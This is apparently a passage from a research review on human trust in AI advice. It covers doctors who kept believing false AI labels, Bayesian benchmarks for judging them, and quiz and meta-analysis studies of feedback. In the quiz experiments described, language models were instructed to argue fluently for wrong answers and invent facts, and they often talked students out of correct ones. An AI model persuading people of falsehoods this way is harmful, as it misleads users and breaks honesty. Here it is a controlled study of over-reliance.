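The best evidence for choosing between these explanations comes from the 52 lay people with abundant budgets in the first experiment of 2025. They treated the two categories of patients almost equally, so they saw similar numbers of recoveries and apparent successes in each. They still rated the drug higher for the favoured patients.

The small difference in their doses cannot explain the ratings. If a label affected ratings only by changing the doses, and ratings rose in a straight line with doses, the gap in ratings could be no larger than the gap in doses, with both measured in standard deviations. It would be smaller if anything else also influenced the ratings. For this group, the gap was about 0.7 for ratings and 0.3 for doses. Counting recoveries by label and being impressed by frequent successes both depend on unequal treatment, so neither can explain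 what these people believed.

In every other group, the gap in doses could be enough to explain the gap in ratings. Among the physicians, the gap was 0.7 for ratings and 0.9 for doses in both experiments, and the other lay groups also had a larger gap in doses than in ratings. The evidence for a direct effect of the label on belief therefore comes from only one group of 52 laypeople.

Unequal treatment probably contributed to the physicians' false belief. Based on the published correlations and standard deviations for Experiment 1, doctors who treated ten percentage points more of the patients labelled low-sensitivity tended to rate the drug about three points higher. At that rate, the difference in treatment between the labels would account for 11 points of the 18.5-point gap in ratings. The weaker relationship among patients labelled high-sensitivity would account for only five. In Experiment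 2, where the gap was 20 points, the same two calculations give 19 and seven points. These figures may be too high, since some doctors will have given more doses because they already believed in the drug.

The budgets provide somewhat better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. Vinas and colleagues conclude from both 2025 experiments that scarcity lowered the ratings for patients with the unfavourable label only because it reduced their doses. But in the second experiment, the doses accounted for only about 62% of the estimated effect. The remainder was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), which is weak grounds for treating it as zero. In the first experiment, the published total does not equal the sum of its two parts, so its figures are harder to interpret.

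Either a strong prior belief or an outcome bonus could produce different ratings under equal treatment, but the prior belief is more likely. Biele and colleagues inferred their bonus from people's choices, and a bonus large enough to change beliefs should have led the participants with abundant budgets to treat highly sensitive patients more often. They barely did, but this is not decisive, because the drug was well worth giving under either label, which left little room for a preference to show.

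Asking participants to rate the drug before the first patient, and again after every 20, would help separate the two explanations. A prior belief should create an initial gap that narrows as outcomes accumulate, while an outcome bonus should keep the gap open however many patients they see. A version in which participants only watched, as in Yarritu and colleagues' experiment, would remove both the unequal treatment and the experience of having followed advice. If people still rated the drug higher for the favoured patients, their beliefs about the labels would have to be the reason. Researchers could also fit both models to the patient-by-patient choices in the 2025 experiments, since those data are public.

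## How far should the evidence have changed a careful learner's mind?

If participants in the 60-patient task began sure of the labels and saw too few patients to change their minds, keeping that belief may have been reasonable. To call it a bias, a researcher needs to know what a perfect reasoner would have believed after the same instructions and outcomes.

### The ideal decision-maker test

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that an experiment can show flawed decisions only if an ideal decision-maker with the same information as the participants could have identified the best decision. By this test, the quality of a decision depends on the information available at the time. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain has decided well even if the day stays dry.

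To work out the best decision, a participant needs to know which states of the world are possible, how probable each one is beforehand (the prior), and how the information on her screen relates to the true state, which Hullman and colleagues call the data-generating model. She also needs a list of possible actions and a rule for scoring each action in each state. An ideal decision-maker uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with what she sees, then picks the action with the highest expected score.

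Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented study in which people book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. Participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time and that each bad booking decision costs them 50 cents. Those who also see explanations follow more of the AI's wrong predictions, so the fictional researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. But nobody tells the participants how often flights are late, so they can't tell whether to follow a warning. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. Its warnings are then right 80% of the time if half of all flights are late, but only about 17% of the time if one flight in 20 is late.

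When experimenters leave out such details, participants fill them in differently. Hullman's blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) calls the resulting variation "heterogeneity by design". Some experimenters defend the omission as realistic, because people outside the laboratory also rely on their own assumptions. Hullman replies that people bring different goals and beliefs to an experiment than to their work, so the assumptions they make in an experiment are a poor guide to those they make at work.

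To see how common the problem is, Hullman and colleagues checked 46 of the studies in Lai and colleagues' survey, all published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them the task had a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Ten of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information, seven in every condition and three in only some. Another 25 did not, and four were described in too little detail to tell. The count involves some judgement, since two of the authors divided the studies and discussed only the difficult ones. An earlier draft of their paper put the figure at six of 35.

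The objection limits what researchers can conclude from such experiments, but an experimenter who randomly assigns advice can still say that it changed people's decisions. The finding that labels affected doctors' treatments and ratings therefore still holds. It is unclear whether the doctors reasoned badly.

### What the physicians had to go on

The instructions in the 60-patient task left out most of what an ideal decision-maker would need. Vinas and colleagues report telling the doctors that highly sensitive patients should improve with higher probability than the others, but not how much higher. The doctors did not know how many patients recover without the drug or how often the AI was right. The paper describes no scoring rule, such as a reward for each recovery or a penalty for each wasted dose. In the first experiment with lay people, Vinas and colleagues paid everyone £1, regardless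 of how many patients recovered.

Outcomes can supply some of this missing information. Hullman and colleagues accept feedback as a way to teach participants how what they see on screen relates to the truth, but warn that one trial teaches very little and that such designs usually need many. They also describe studies in which participants hear that a model has a certain accuracy and then experience a different one. They think this contradiction makes it hard to judge participants' behaviour, especially when they receive feedback.

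In the 60-patient task, the researchers deliberately made the outcomes contradict the instructions to see which source people would believe. A fair judgement of the doctors therefore depends on how strong that contradiction was.

### Experiment 1 as a problem for Bayes' rule

The instructions never defined the labels in numbers, so the following calculation is illustrative. Suppose that if the labels are right, 80% of treated patients with high sensitivity recover, and 50% of those with low sensitivity do. If the labels are wrong, 70% of treated patients recover in both groups, as they did in the experiment. Suppose also that 20% of untreated patients recover in either case, so that only treated patients help to show whether the labels are right.

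Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the outcome if the labels are wrong ÷ probability if they are right)

| Treated patient | Probability if labels right | Probability if labels wrong | Odds that labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive, recovers | 0.80 | 0.70 | × 0.875 |
| Highly sensitive, does not recover | 0.20 | 0.30 | × 1.5 |
| Lowly sensitive, recovers | 0.50 | 0.70 | × 1.4 |
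| Lowly sensitive, does not recover | 0.50 | 0.30 | × 0.6 |

The average doctor treated about 27 highly sensitive patients and 17 lowly sensitive ones. If 70% of each group recovered, the first group's results multiply the odds that the labels were wrong by about 2.1 and the second group's by about 4, which makes about 8 together. A doctor who began 90% sure that the labels were right, or at odds of 9 to 1, should have ended about 52% sure.

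The smaller group, the low-sensitivity patients, provides more of the evidence because "labels right" and "labels wrong" differ by 20 percentage points for them and by only 10 for the others. A doctor who wanted to test the AI would therefore have learned most by treating the patients it predicted would benefit least. If she had treated 27 patients in each group, the ratio would have been about 19 to 1 and her belief would have fallen to about 32%. At the average doctor's treatment rates, she would have needed about 145 patients before her belief fell to 5%.

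Those figures are for typical results, but even a perfect reasoner could see misleading ones by chance. If each recovery had been drawn independently, roughly one doctor in seven would have seen outcomes that favoured the labels. This would have happened less often if the physicians' version, like the lay one, kept recoveries close to the intended rates.

A doctor who is 52% sure of the labels should still rate the drug differently for the two groups. If the labels are right, the drug adds 60 points for highly sensitive patients and 30 for the others. If they are wrong, it adds 50 for everyone. Weighting these by her belief gives ratings of about 55 and 40, a gap of about 15 points. The doctors' actual gap was 18.5 points. A doctor who had learned nothing from the outcomes would still have been 90% sure, and her gap would have been 27 points.

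The closeness of 15 and 18.5 shows that a gap of this size is compatible with careful learning, but not that the doctors were good Bayesians. The closeness depends on invented recovery rates, and the doctors' ratings were higher than the calculated ones for both groups.

The result is very sensitive to what the doctor thought the labels promised:

| Recovery if treated, "labels right" (highly / lowly sensitive) | Evidence for "labels wrong" | Belief in labels, starting from 90% |
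|---|---|---|
| 75% / 65% | 1.3 to 1 | 87% |
| 80% / 50% | 8 to 1 | 52% |
| 90% / 30% | about 18,000 to 1 | under 0.1% |

Doctors who read the same instructions could have taken the labels to mean either a modest difference or a dramatic one. A doctor who expected a modest difference had almost no reason to stop trusting the labels, while one who expected a dramatic difference should have stopped long before the sixtieth patient. We therefore can't judge whether a doctor reasoned badly without knowing what that doctor expected.

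The doctors' decisions about whom to treat are harder to justify than their ratings. Even if the labels were right in the main example, half of the lowly sensitive patients would recover with the drug and only a fifth without it, so a doctor who wanted recoveries should have given it to nearly all of them. She would have needed to leave some untreated at first to find out whether the drug worked. But by the end, the average doctor had seen about 12 of 17 treated patients in this group recover, compared with about three of 13 untreated ones. Withholding the drug from so many makes sense only if she thought each dose had some drawback, such as side effects. The paper mentions none, though a physician might well assume an experimental drug had some.

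### The evidence that the drug was useless

In Experiment 2 the doctors also had to judge whether the drug worked at all, and on this question the outcomes were much less ambiguous. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether the drug raises the recovery rate by 50 percentage points or has no effect, and that 70% of treated patients recover in either case. Only the untreated patients then help the doctor decide. If the drug adds 50 points, 20% of them should recover, compared with 70% if it adds nothing. Each untreated patient who recovers therefore multiplies the odds that the drug adds nothing by 3.5, and each one who fails to recover multiplies those odds by 0.375.

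The average doctor left six or seven highly sensitive patients untreated. At a 70% recovery rate, their results favour the drug adding nothing over its adding 50 percentage points by about 44 to 1. A doctor who began 90% sure that the drug worked for this group should have ended about 17% sure. For the 19 untreated patients with the other label, the results favour the drug adding nothing by more than 60,000 to 1. To remain 90% sure that it added 50 points for them, a doctor would have had to start with odds of more than 500,000 to 1 in its favour, although the instructions described the drug as unproven.

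The doctors nevertheless gave the drug average ratings of 68 and 47. If 70% of treated patients recover, a rating of 68 implies that only 2% would recover without the drug. But doctors had, on average, seen four or five of their six or seven untreated highly sensitive patients recover.

The 60,000 to 1 figure depends on the size of the effect being tested. If the alternative were a drug that adds 20 points, the results from the same 19 patients would favour "adds nothing" by only about 5 to 1. A doctor who suspected a small benefit could therefore have kept that view. But the average ratings were much higher than 20, so weak evidence may excuse much of the failure in Experiment 1 but little of it in Experiment 2.

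### Doctors who treated everyone

Doctors left an average of six or seven patients untreated, but some left none. In Experiment 2, the treatment rate for highly sensitive patients averaged 78%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Since 100% was only one standard deviation above the average, a fair number of doctors probably treated all or nearly all of this group. A doctor who left only two untreated would typically have had evidence of about 3 to 1, and one who left none untreated could not directly compare treated and untreated patients.

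Even so, such a doctor could have learned from the other group. The labels described how well patients would respond to the drug, and nothing in them implied that highly sensitive patients were less likely to recover without it. If 13 of 19 untreated patients with the other label got better, a careful doctor would suspect that the disease often clears up without treatment. Only a doctor who treated nearly everybody under both labels had no way to discover that the drug was useless, and she had no grounds beyond her initial beliefs for thinking that it worked.

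In Experiment 1, the equivalent case is a doctor who followed the labels strictly, treating all 30 highly sensitive patients and none of the others. Under the main assumptions, her evidence against the labels would have been only about 2.3 to 1. If she began 90% sure of them, she should have ended about 80% sure. By obeying the AI, she would have missed most of the evidence against it.

### Ignorance, memory and deference

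In both calculations, the doctor has two precise possibilities to compare, but no participant had these. A real doctor had to consider many possible recovery rates at once, which usually weakens the evidence against any particular belief.

This matters a lot for the labels, as the different readings of "highly sensitive" show, but less for the useless drug. A doctor with no idea of the recovery rates might treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. In Experiment 2 she might then see eight of 11 treated lowly sensitive patients recover, and 13 of 19 untreated ones. Her best estimates would be 69% with the drug and 67% without it, a benefit of about 3 points. The standard deviation of that benefit is large, at about 16 points, but a benefit of 47 points would still be very unlikely.

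Limited memory might excuse the doctors' errors, but it would not make their ratings correct, because an ideal decision-maker forgets nothing. The doctors had to keep track of eight totals (recoveries and failures, with and without the drug, under each label), and the paper mentions no warning that they would later have to estimate the drug's effect. If they simply lost count, their errors would have little to do with faith in AI. A hospital that relied on them to notice a bad classification would have the same problem either way.

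Vinas and colleagues suggest that the habit of following validated systems might justify doctors' continued belief in the labels. This habit amounts to a stronger starting belief. A doctor who began 99% sure of the labels in Experiment 1 should still have been about 92% sure at the end. Such confidence would be sensible if hospitals validated nearly every system they gave her. But the habit cannot fully explain why people kept believing the labels, because lay people with no such training did too.

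A stronger defence of the ratings in Experiment 2 is that doctors may have taken "effective" to mean the share of treated patients who recover. That reading doesn't explain why their ratings differed by label, but weak evidence could. Under the assumptions used for Experiment 1, the results of the patients treated in Experiment 2 favour "labels wrong" by only about 5 to 1. A doctor who began 90% sure of the labels would still be about 65% sure, and her two ratings should differ by about 20 points, as the doctors' ratings did. The case for irrationality in Experiment 2 therefore depends on whether the doctors understood that they had to subtract the recovery rate without the drug.

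### Measurements that would settle the question

Hullman and colleagues distinguish four points, apart from misunderstanding the task, at which a person can fall short of the ideal. Each would require a different measurement in the 60-patient task.

| Source of loss | What it would mean for a doctor | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior loss | Her starting belief differs from the one the researchers assume | Ask for expected recovery rates before the first patient |
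| Receiver loss | She misses or misreads outcomes | Ask how many patients of each kind recovered |
| Updating loss | She takes in the outcomes but revises her belief too little | Ask for her belief at intervals and compare it with Bayes' rule |
| Optimisation loss | Her doses or ratings do not match her belief | Compare them with the recovery rates she reports |

Payment could encourage honest answers. Under a proper scoring rule, people do best on average by reporting exactly what they believe. One such rule sets the penalty at the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 70% chance of recovery expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%.

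Researchers could start on this question without a new experiment. Berger and colleagues say that few datasets on AI advice are public and call for more researchers to share trial-by-trial results, but the data from the physicians' experiments are already public. Using each doctor's own treatments and outcomes, a researcher could calculate how strongly the doctor would have had to believe in the labels, or in the drug, at the start for her final ratings to be reasonable. For many doctors, a starting belief of 90% would be easy to defend, but 99.999% would not.

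## Does showing people the right answers teach them when to distrust an AI?

In the 60-patient task, doctors saw whether each patient recovered, but nobody told them whether the AI had labelled that patient correctly. If the false belief persisted because the evidence against it was indirect, direct evidence should correct it more effectively. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments with quiz questions and a language model deliberately set up to give some wrong answers.

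### Four conversations and a fifth question

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Each question had two options, and students rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. They got 49% right, which is about chance. Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had assigned it an answer to argue for and allowed it to invent facts. After each conversation, which lasted a little over a minute on average, the student answered again and then saw the correct answer.

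On the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. It agreed with the student's first answer on two of these questions and disagreed on the other two. On the fifth question it always disagreed. The main measure was the persuasion rate, the share of disagreements in which the student adopted the model's answer.

| Model's record on the first four questions | First question | Fourth question | Fifth question |
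|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

Students learned something from the answers, since the always-wrong model lost more than a third of its influence over the first four questions. Its influence rose back to 61% on the fifth, but this isn't evidence that they forgot, because the researchers chose that question from those the student felt least sure about (21% confidence on average) and the first four from those the student felt surest about (91%). The researchers estimated that people this unsure would change their answer about 40% of the time by chance, which leaves about 21 percentage points due to the model.

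It also did not mislead 61% of the students. On the fifth question, the model argued for the right answer with half the students in every group, so its earlier record no longer predicted whether it was right, though the students could not have known this. Across all three groups, 51% of students had the right answer before the fifth conversation and 47% had it afterward.

The model had just been wrong four times, so a student who took that record at face value should have kept her own answer when the model disagreed. On a two-option question, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because you can choose the other answer. But how far four errors should move her depends on what she thought of the model beforehand, as it did for the doctors. Suppose she treated every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After four errors, she should expect the model to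 be right one time in six. If 0% confidence means a coin toss, then 21% confidence means about a 60% chance of being right, and the model's disagreement should raise her confidence in her own answer from 60% to about 88%.

Suppose instead that she had used chatbots before and counts that experience as ten earlier conversations, with the model right in nine. Four errors lower its record to nine out of 14, or 64%, so she should lean very slightly towards its answer. Many students presumably had such experience. Jones and colleagues did not ask them how accurate they expected the model to be, so the 61% could as easily reflect a sensible reluctance to judge the model on a few errors as credulity.

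### The same conversations without the answers

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 new students but did not show them the correct answers. On the fifth question, the model persuaded 90% of students when it had always been right and 89% when it had always been wrong. Its influence did not change over the first four questions in any group.

The researchers had run these two experiments at different times, so they repeated the comparison in a third, randomly assigning 420 students to see the answers or not. They also made it much harder for the model to persuade students on the fifth question. They chose the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer, so whenever it succeeded, the student switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Half the students had conversations as before, and the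 other half saw only a hint, a single message that named an answer without giving reasons.

| Share of students persuaded of a false answer | Correct answers shown | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, model right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, model wrong four times | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, model right four times | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, model wrong four times | 6% | 16% |

In the conversations without answers, the always-wrong model did better than the always-right one, by 48% to 38%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Four rounds of false arguments had no detectable effect on students' willingness to be persuaded.

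When students were shown the right answers, the gap was 46 points in the expected direction. The always-wrong model still persuaded 21% of students to give up an answer they had been nearly certain of. That rate is not significantly above the roughly 3% expected by chance, but with only about 50 students in the group, the study could have missed a real effect.

### How a good record helps a false claim

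Each row of the table compares students who heard the same kind of false claim from a model with the same record. Seeing the answers cut the persuasion rate by 27 points when that record was bad and raised it by 29 points when it was good, so feedback moved students' trust from the bad model to the good one. It did not make them harder to fool overall, since the average rate over the two kinds of model was 44% with the answers and 43% without them.

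Feedback should do that for someone choosing between advisers. It is less helpful to someone supervising a system that is usually right, because confirmed successes make the system's next error more convincing. In this experiment, four successes were enough to have that effect.

The increase for the good model also complicates Jones and colleagues' conclusion that trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained". The fourth experiment supports the claim that trust starts high, since people sided with the model in 83% of disagreements on the first question, before they knew anything about it. But if the groups had roughly 50 students each, the difference between 67% and 38% is about three times its standard error, so the students who saw that the model was usually right probably did gain trust in it. The first two experiments left little room for such a gain, because the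 model persuaded about 90% of people even when they weren't shown the right answers.

The fourth experiment tested for a gain directly. The persuasion rate for a model that had always been right rose from 83% on the first question to 90% on the fifth, which was not a significant increase. As the paper acknowledges, this test was biased against finding a gain, because the model mostly defended true answers on the first question but did so only half the time on the fifth. When the researchers removed this difference, the rise was 16 points, from 74% to 90%, and just significant (p = 0.04). It was no longer significant when they used all the first conversations and adjusted for whether the claim was true.

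### What the model's reasons added

In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of students to give up their correct answer, compared with 17% for hints. On the main measure, a good record helped both by a similar amount. Jones and colleagues interpret this as a sign that students just learned whether the source tends to be right or wrong. The conversations had a further persuasive effect of their own.

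Reasons also gave students something to check, and made them better at telling the model's true claims from its false ones. On the first four questions, students who received no feedback accepted 81% of the model's true claims and 48% of its false ones when it disagreed with them in conversation. For hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured as d′, was about 0.9 for conversations and roughly zero for hints, counting a rejected false claim as a hit and a rejected true claim as a false alarm. But reasons also made students more willing to accept any claim, so they accepted a larger share of the false ones too.

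People's ability to tell true claims from false ones depended on how confident they were. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a true claim had an advantage of about 17 points over a false one among people who were 90% confident in their first answer, and about one point among people who were 50% confident. Students who rated themselves as more expert in a field were more accurate in it, but not clearly harder to talk out of a right answer. Students who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

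In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online each received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. Both kinds of adviser had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer, and everyone saw the correct answers. The people being advised were not told which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those talking to GPT-5 guessed correctly. On the fifth question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after being right four times and 55% after being right twice. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

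The most likely reason a perfect record did so little for human advisers is that they often defended right answers badly. Even when their assigned answer was true, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One explained that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". A listener who hears a bad explanation and then learns that the answer was right has reason to think the adviser was lucky. The comparison does not show that people prefer machines as such, because GPT-5's messages were about four times as long and much better informed.

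### Rejecting a claim without doubting the adviser

Students' opinions of the model were more accurate than their behaviour. After the first experiment, they rated how often it had been wrong, from 1 to 7, giving the always-right model an average of 3.0 and the always-wrong one 5.6. They rated the always-wrong model's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, even though they had followed it on 61% of the fifth questions. They could not tell from the right answers why it had been wrong. Someone had instructed it to mislead them, but they thought unintentional errors were about as likely an explanation.

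In the second experiment, students who weren't shown the right answers rejected nearly half of the always-wrong model's claims when it disagreed with them on the first four questions, but only 17% of the always-right model's. They could evidently tell that some of the claims were false. Yet on the fifth question, they trusted both models equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that a student may be sure enough to keep her own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the model is unreliable.

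Such modesty is reasonable, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who are wrong that often when nearly certain have little basis for judging someone else's answers. The design also prevented students from judging the model's accuracy by counting how often it agreed with them. Two of each student's first four answers were right and two were wrong, so the model agreed with two and disagreed with two whether or not it was telling the truth. Even an ideal reasoner could have learned only from the quality of the arguments, and GPT-4.5 argued fluently for either side.

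People can discount bad advice without feedback when it is obviously wrong. In the general-knowledge experiments described earlier, Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people relied less on a poor adviser even when nobody revealed the answers. The advisers gave dates, and anyone who knows roughly when the US constitution was signed can tell that an adviser who says 1450 doesn't know. An answer of "A" instead of "B" gives no such clue. The early errors in *Bias in the Loop* may have been similarly hard to recognize, and crowdworkers did not become more suspicious when nobody pointed them out.

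### Feedback in 74 earlier studies

Jones and colleagues measured persuasion, but an employer also wants to know whether a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call this synergy in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, and looked for it in 370 results from 106 experiments. They distinguish it from augmentation, which requires only that the pair do better than the person alone.

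To compare experiments that scored performance in different ways, they used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If the pair averages 70% correct, the AI alone averages 74%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, then g is −0.4, before a slight correction for small samples. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

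On average, people did better with an AI than without one (augmentation, g = 0.64), but the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (synergy, g = −0.23). The pair did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, for example, people working alone classified 81% of bird photographs correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people managed 55% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

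Most people in these experiments never learned whether they were right. Berger and colleagues reanalyzed the same 370 results, splitting them into 98 from conditions with outcome feedback and 272 from conditions without it. They also looked at whether the AI had explained its advice, which had made no significant difference in the original analysis.

| Condition | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
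|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A credible interval is the range in which the true value probably lies, given the data and the statistical model. Only the interval for explanations without feedback excludes zero. The evidence that feedback makes a difference is a little stronger than the evidence about synergy either with or without it. Berger and colleagues put the probability that synergy is higher with feedback at 84% overall and at 97% when the AI explained its advice. When the AI gave no explanations, they found no sign that feedback mattered.

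They take this to mean that an explanation helps only people who can find out whether to believe it. A loan officer who reads that the AI rejected an applicant because of "irregular income" can learn from later repayments whether irregular income is a good reason. Without that information, the explanation only makes the advice sound more convincing. Similarly, when nobody showed the students the answers, the language model's reasons made them more likely to accept false claims.

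Berger and colleagues stress that these estimates are correlational. None of the 74 studies compared feedback with no feedback, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways. For example, they may have used tasks at which people and AI were about equally good, and relative skill was among the strongest influences on synergy. Berger and colleagues reran the analysis, adding each of the original moderators in turn, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. This makes a single rival explanation less likely, but a combination of several could still account for the effects.

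The evidence is also thin. One paper by Bansal and colleagues contributed more than a third of the results with feedback, and only 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. Most of the studies reported only average performance over a whole session, though, which could hide part of the benefit of learning. In three datasets with results for every trial, Berger and colleagues found that people came to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, but only when the task contained signals they could use to judge when to agree.

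Jones and colleagues' third experiment comes close to the missing test because it randomly assigned both feedback and reasons. If feedback is valuable mainly when an AI explains itself, seeing the right answers should have helped people tell the good model from the bad one more in conversations than in hints. The difference was in that direction but was not significant (p = 0.31). The experiment confirms that feedback changes which model people trust, but leaves open whether it has a larger effect when people have reasons they can check.

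### Being told how accurate an AI is

If people cannot see the right answers, telling them how often the AI is right might be the next best thing. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tried this with 377 US residents in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. (A DGP is a data-generating process, here whatever produces the AI's recommendations.) Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. They could earn a $6 bonus for accurate estimates. As the paper describes the procedure, participants were never shown anyone's real age.

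About half the participants knew nothing about the AI. The others learned that it was right about 76% of the time, and a message in every round repeated how often it recognised people over 21 (83%) and under 21 (70%). Both groups revised their estimates in much the same way, and their final accuracy did not differ significantly. When the researchers asked afterwards how often the AI had been right, the informed group said 68% on average and the uninformed group said 67%.

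Participants used the AI much less than its accuracy warranted. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%. By that measure, participants' first estimates were right 62% of the time and their final ones 66%. If they had always adopted the AI's answer, they would have been right 76% of the time. The AI outperformed the unaided judgement of 98% of participants.

Participants who were unsure adjusted their estimates less than Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 45% chance that someone is over 21, and the AI says "over". The AI says this for 83% of people over 21 and 30% of those under, so if its judgment is independent of hers, she should raise her estimate to about 69%. People whose first estimates were just below 50% moved by only eight points on average. Those who had been nearly certain that a person was under 21 moved much further, from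 2.5% to about 32%, though the rule would have taken them only to about 7%. Their larger shift may have been wise, because first estimates were wrong so often that near-certainty was rarely justified.

Participants did not come to rely on the AI more over the 160 rounds, even though it was better at estimating ages than nearly all of them. After a recommendation that seemed plainly wrong to them, they may have trusted the next one slightly less, but the effect was close to zero once the researchers accounted for other differences. No participant was shown the real ages, so those who disagreed with the AI could not know whether they or the AI had made the mistake. The experiment therefore cannot show how much seeing the real ages would have helped.

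### When people lose too much trust

Feedback can also put people off a good adviser by showing them its mistakes. In the paper that named algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing it err, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. One reason may be that people expect machines to be perfect. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) found that people choosing between forecasters give more weight to the chance of a perfect prediction than to overall accuracy, so an algorithm that is usually close but seldom exact will disappoint them. Telling people beforehand how often the algorithm errs might soften this reaction, since they would expect some mistakes.

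In an older experiment that didn't involve computers, Arkes and colleagues (1986) gave participants a simple rule for judging from three grades whether a student had made the honours list. The rule was right 70% of the time. Most people departed from it and scored worse than if they had always followed it, and they departed from it more when they received feedback. Anyone who follows such a rule and sees the answers will see it fail in three cases out of ten, and each failure looks like one that a cleverer judge would have avoided.

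Seeing the quiz answers could not have affected trust in the always-right model this way, because that model made no mistakes until the fifth question. The half-right model did make mistakes, but its advice on two-option questions was no better than guessing, so nobody could distrust it too much. In the fourth experiment, 55% of people still followed its advice over an answer they had been about 90% sure of. Jones and colleagues therefore did not test the case most like a useful AI system, one that is right more often than its user but still makes visible errors.

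In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked people to estimate the size of a crowd in a photograph, gave them advice, and let them revise their estimates. The advice supposedly came either from an algorithm or from the average guess of 5,000 people. In their third experiment, half the advice was the true number and half was twice the true number, which let them test whether people judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than other people's.

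People gave less weight to bad advice from both sources, with the weight of advice falling by 0.11 when it was attributed to the crowd and by more than 0.14 when it was attributed to the algorithm. Bogert and colleagues conclude that people penalise algorithms more for bad advice. But as far as the paper describes the procedure, participants never saw the true numbers. They discounted a figure because it looked too high, as Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants could discount an absurd date, and not because it had been proven wrong. The algorithm's advice lost more weight because it started with more, and the published estimates suggest that its bad advice still carried slightly more weight than equally bad advice from the crowd.

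GPT-5's record had a similar effect in the quiz. The model was 35 points less persuasive when it got two of the first four questions right instead of all four, while human advisers were six points less persuasive. Even so, the model with two right answers persuaded slightly more people than humans with the same record. In both experiments, people responded more strongly to the quality of the machine's advice than to the quality of human advice, but they did not end up trusting the machine less. These results differ from the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues describe. Their participants had to choose between an algorithm and a human forecaster, whereas participants in these two experiments could take as much or as little of the advice as they liked.

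### Why an answer teaches more than a recovery

The students in the quiz learned to distrust a bad adviser in four questions, while most of the doctors still believed the false labels after 60 patients. The main difference is that each answer showed the students whether the model had been right, but one patient's recovery couldn't show the doctors whether a label was true. A single answer is enough to distinguish a model that is always right from one that is always wrong. Even telling an AI that is right 85% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time, at odds of nine to one, takes only about 30 answers on average. In the illustrative calculation for the first experiment with physicians, all 60 patients gave odds of only about eight to one against the labels.

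Whatever she decided, the student also found out whether the model's claim was true, while a doctor who followed the labels missed much of the evidence against them. The student also had almost nothing to remember, because the claim and the right answer appeared within minutes of each other and in the same form.

The quiz feedback also came from a source that students had no reason to doubt. Students without feedback had evidence against the model too, because they had found arguments unconvincing, but it did not affect what they did next. People may stop trusting an adviser only when somebody they regard as an authority tells them it has made a mistake.

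The two sets of experiments differ in many other ways, so this explanation is an inference. The students heard at the start that the adviser might not always be correct, while the doctors received the AI's classification as part of the description of the disease. The quiz measured whether people followed an adviser on the next question, and the patient task measured what they believed about a drug. The students' behaviour also lagged behind their opinions, so measuring behaviour alone might have understated how much they knew.

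An experimenter could make the two tasks more alike by changing either one. Because the patients are fictitious, the screen could show after each decision both what happened and what would have happened with the other choice, so that every patient counted towards the recovery rates with and without the drug. If doctors then stopped relying on the labels, indirect evidence had been the obstacle. In the quiz, the screen could show answers that were right only 70% of the time, and students could be told this. They would then have to judge the model over many questions, as the doctors had to judge the labels.

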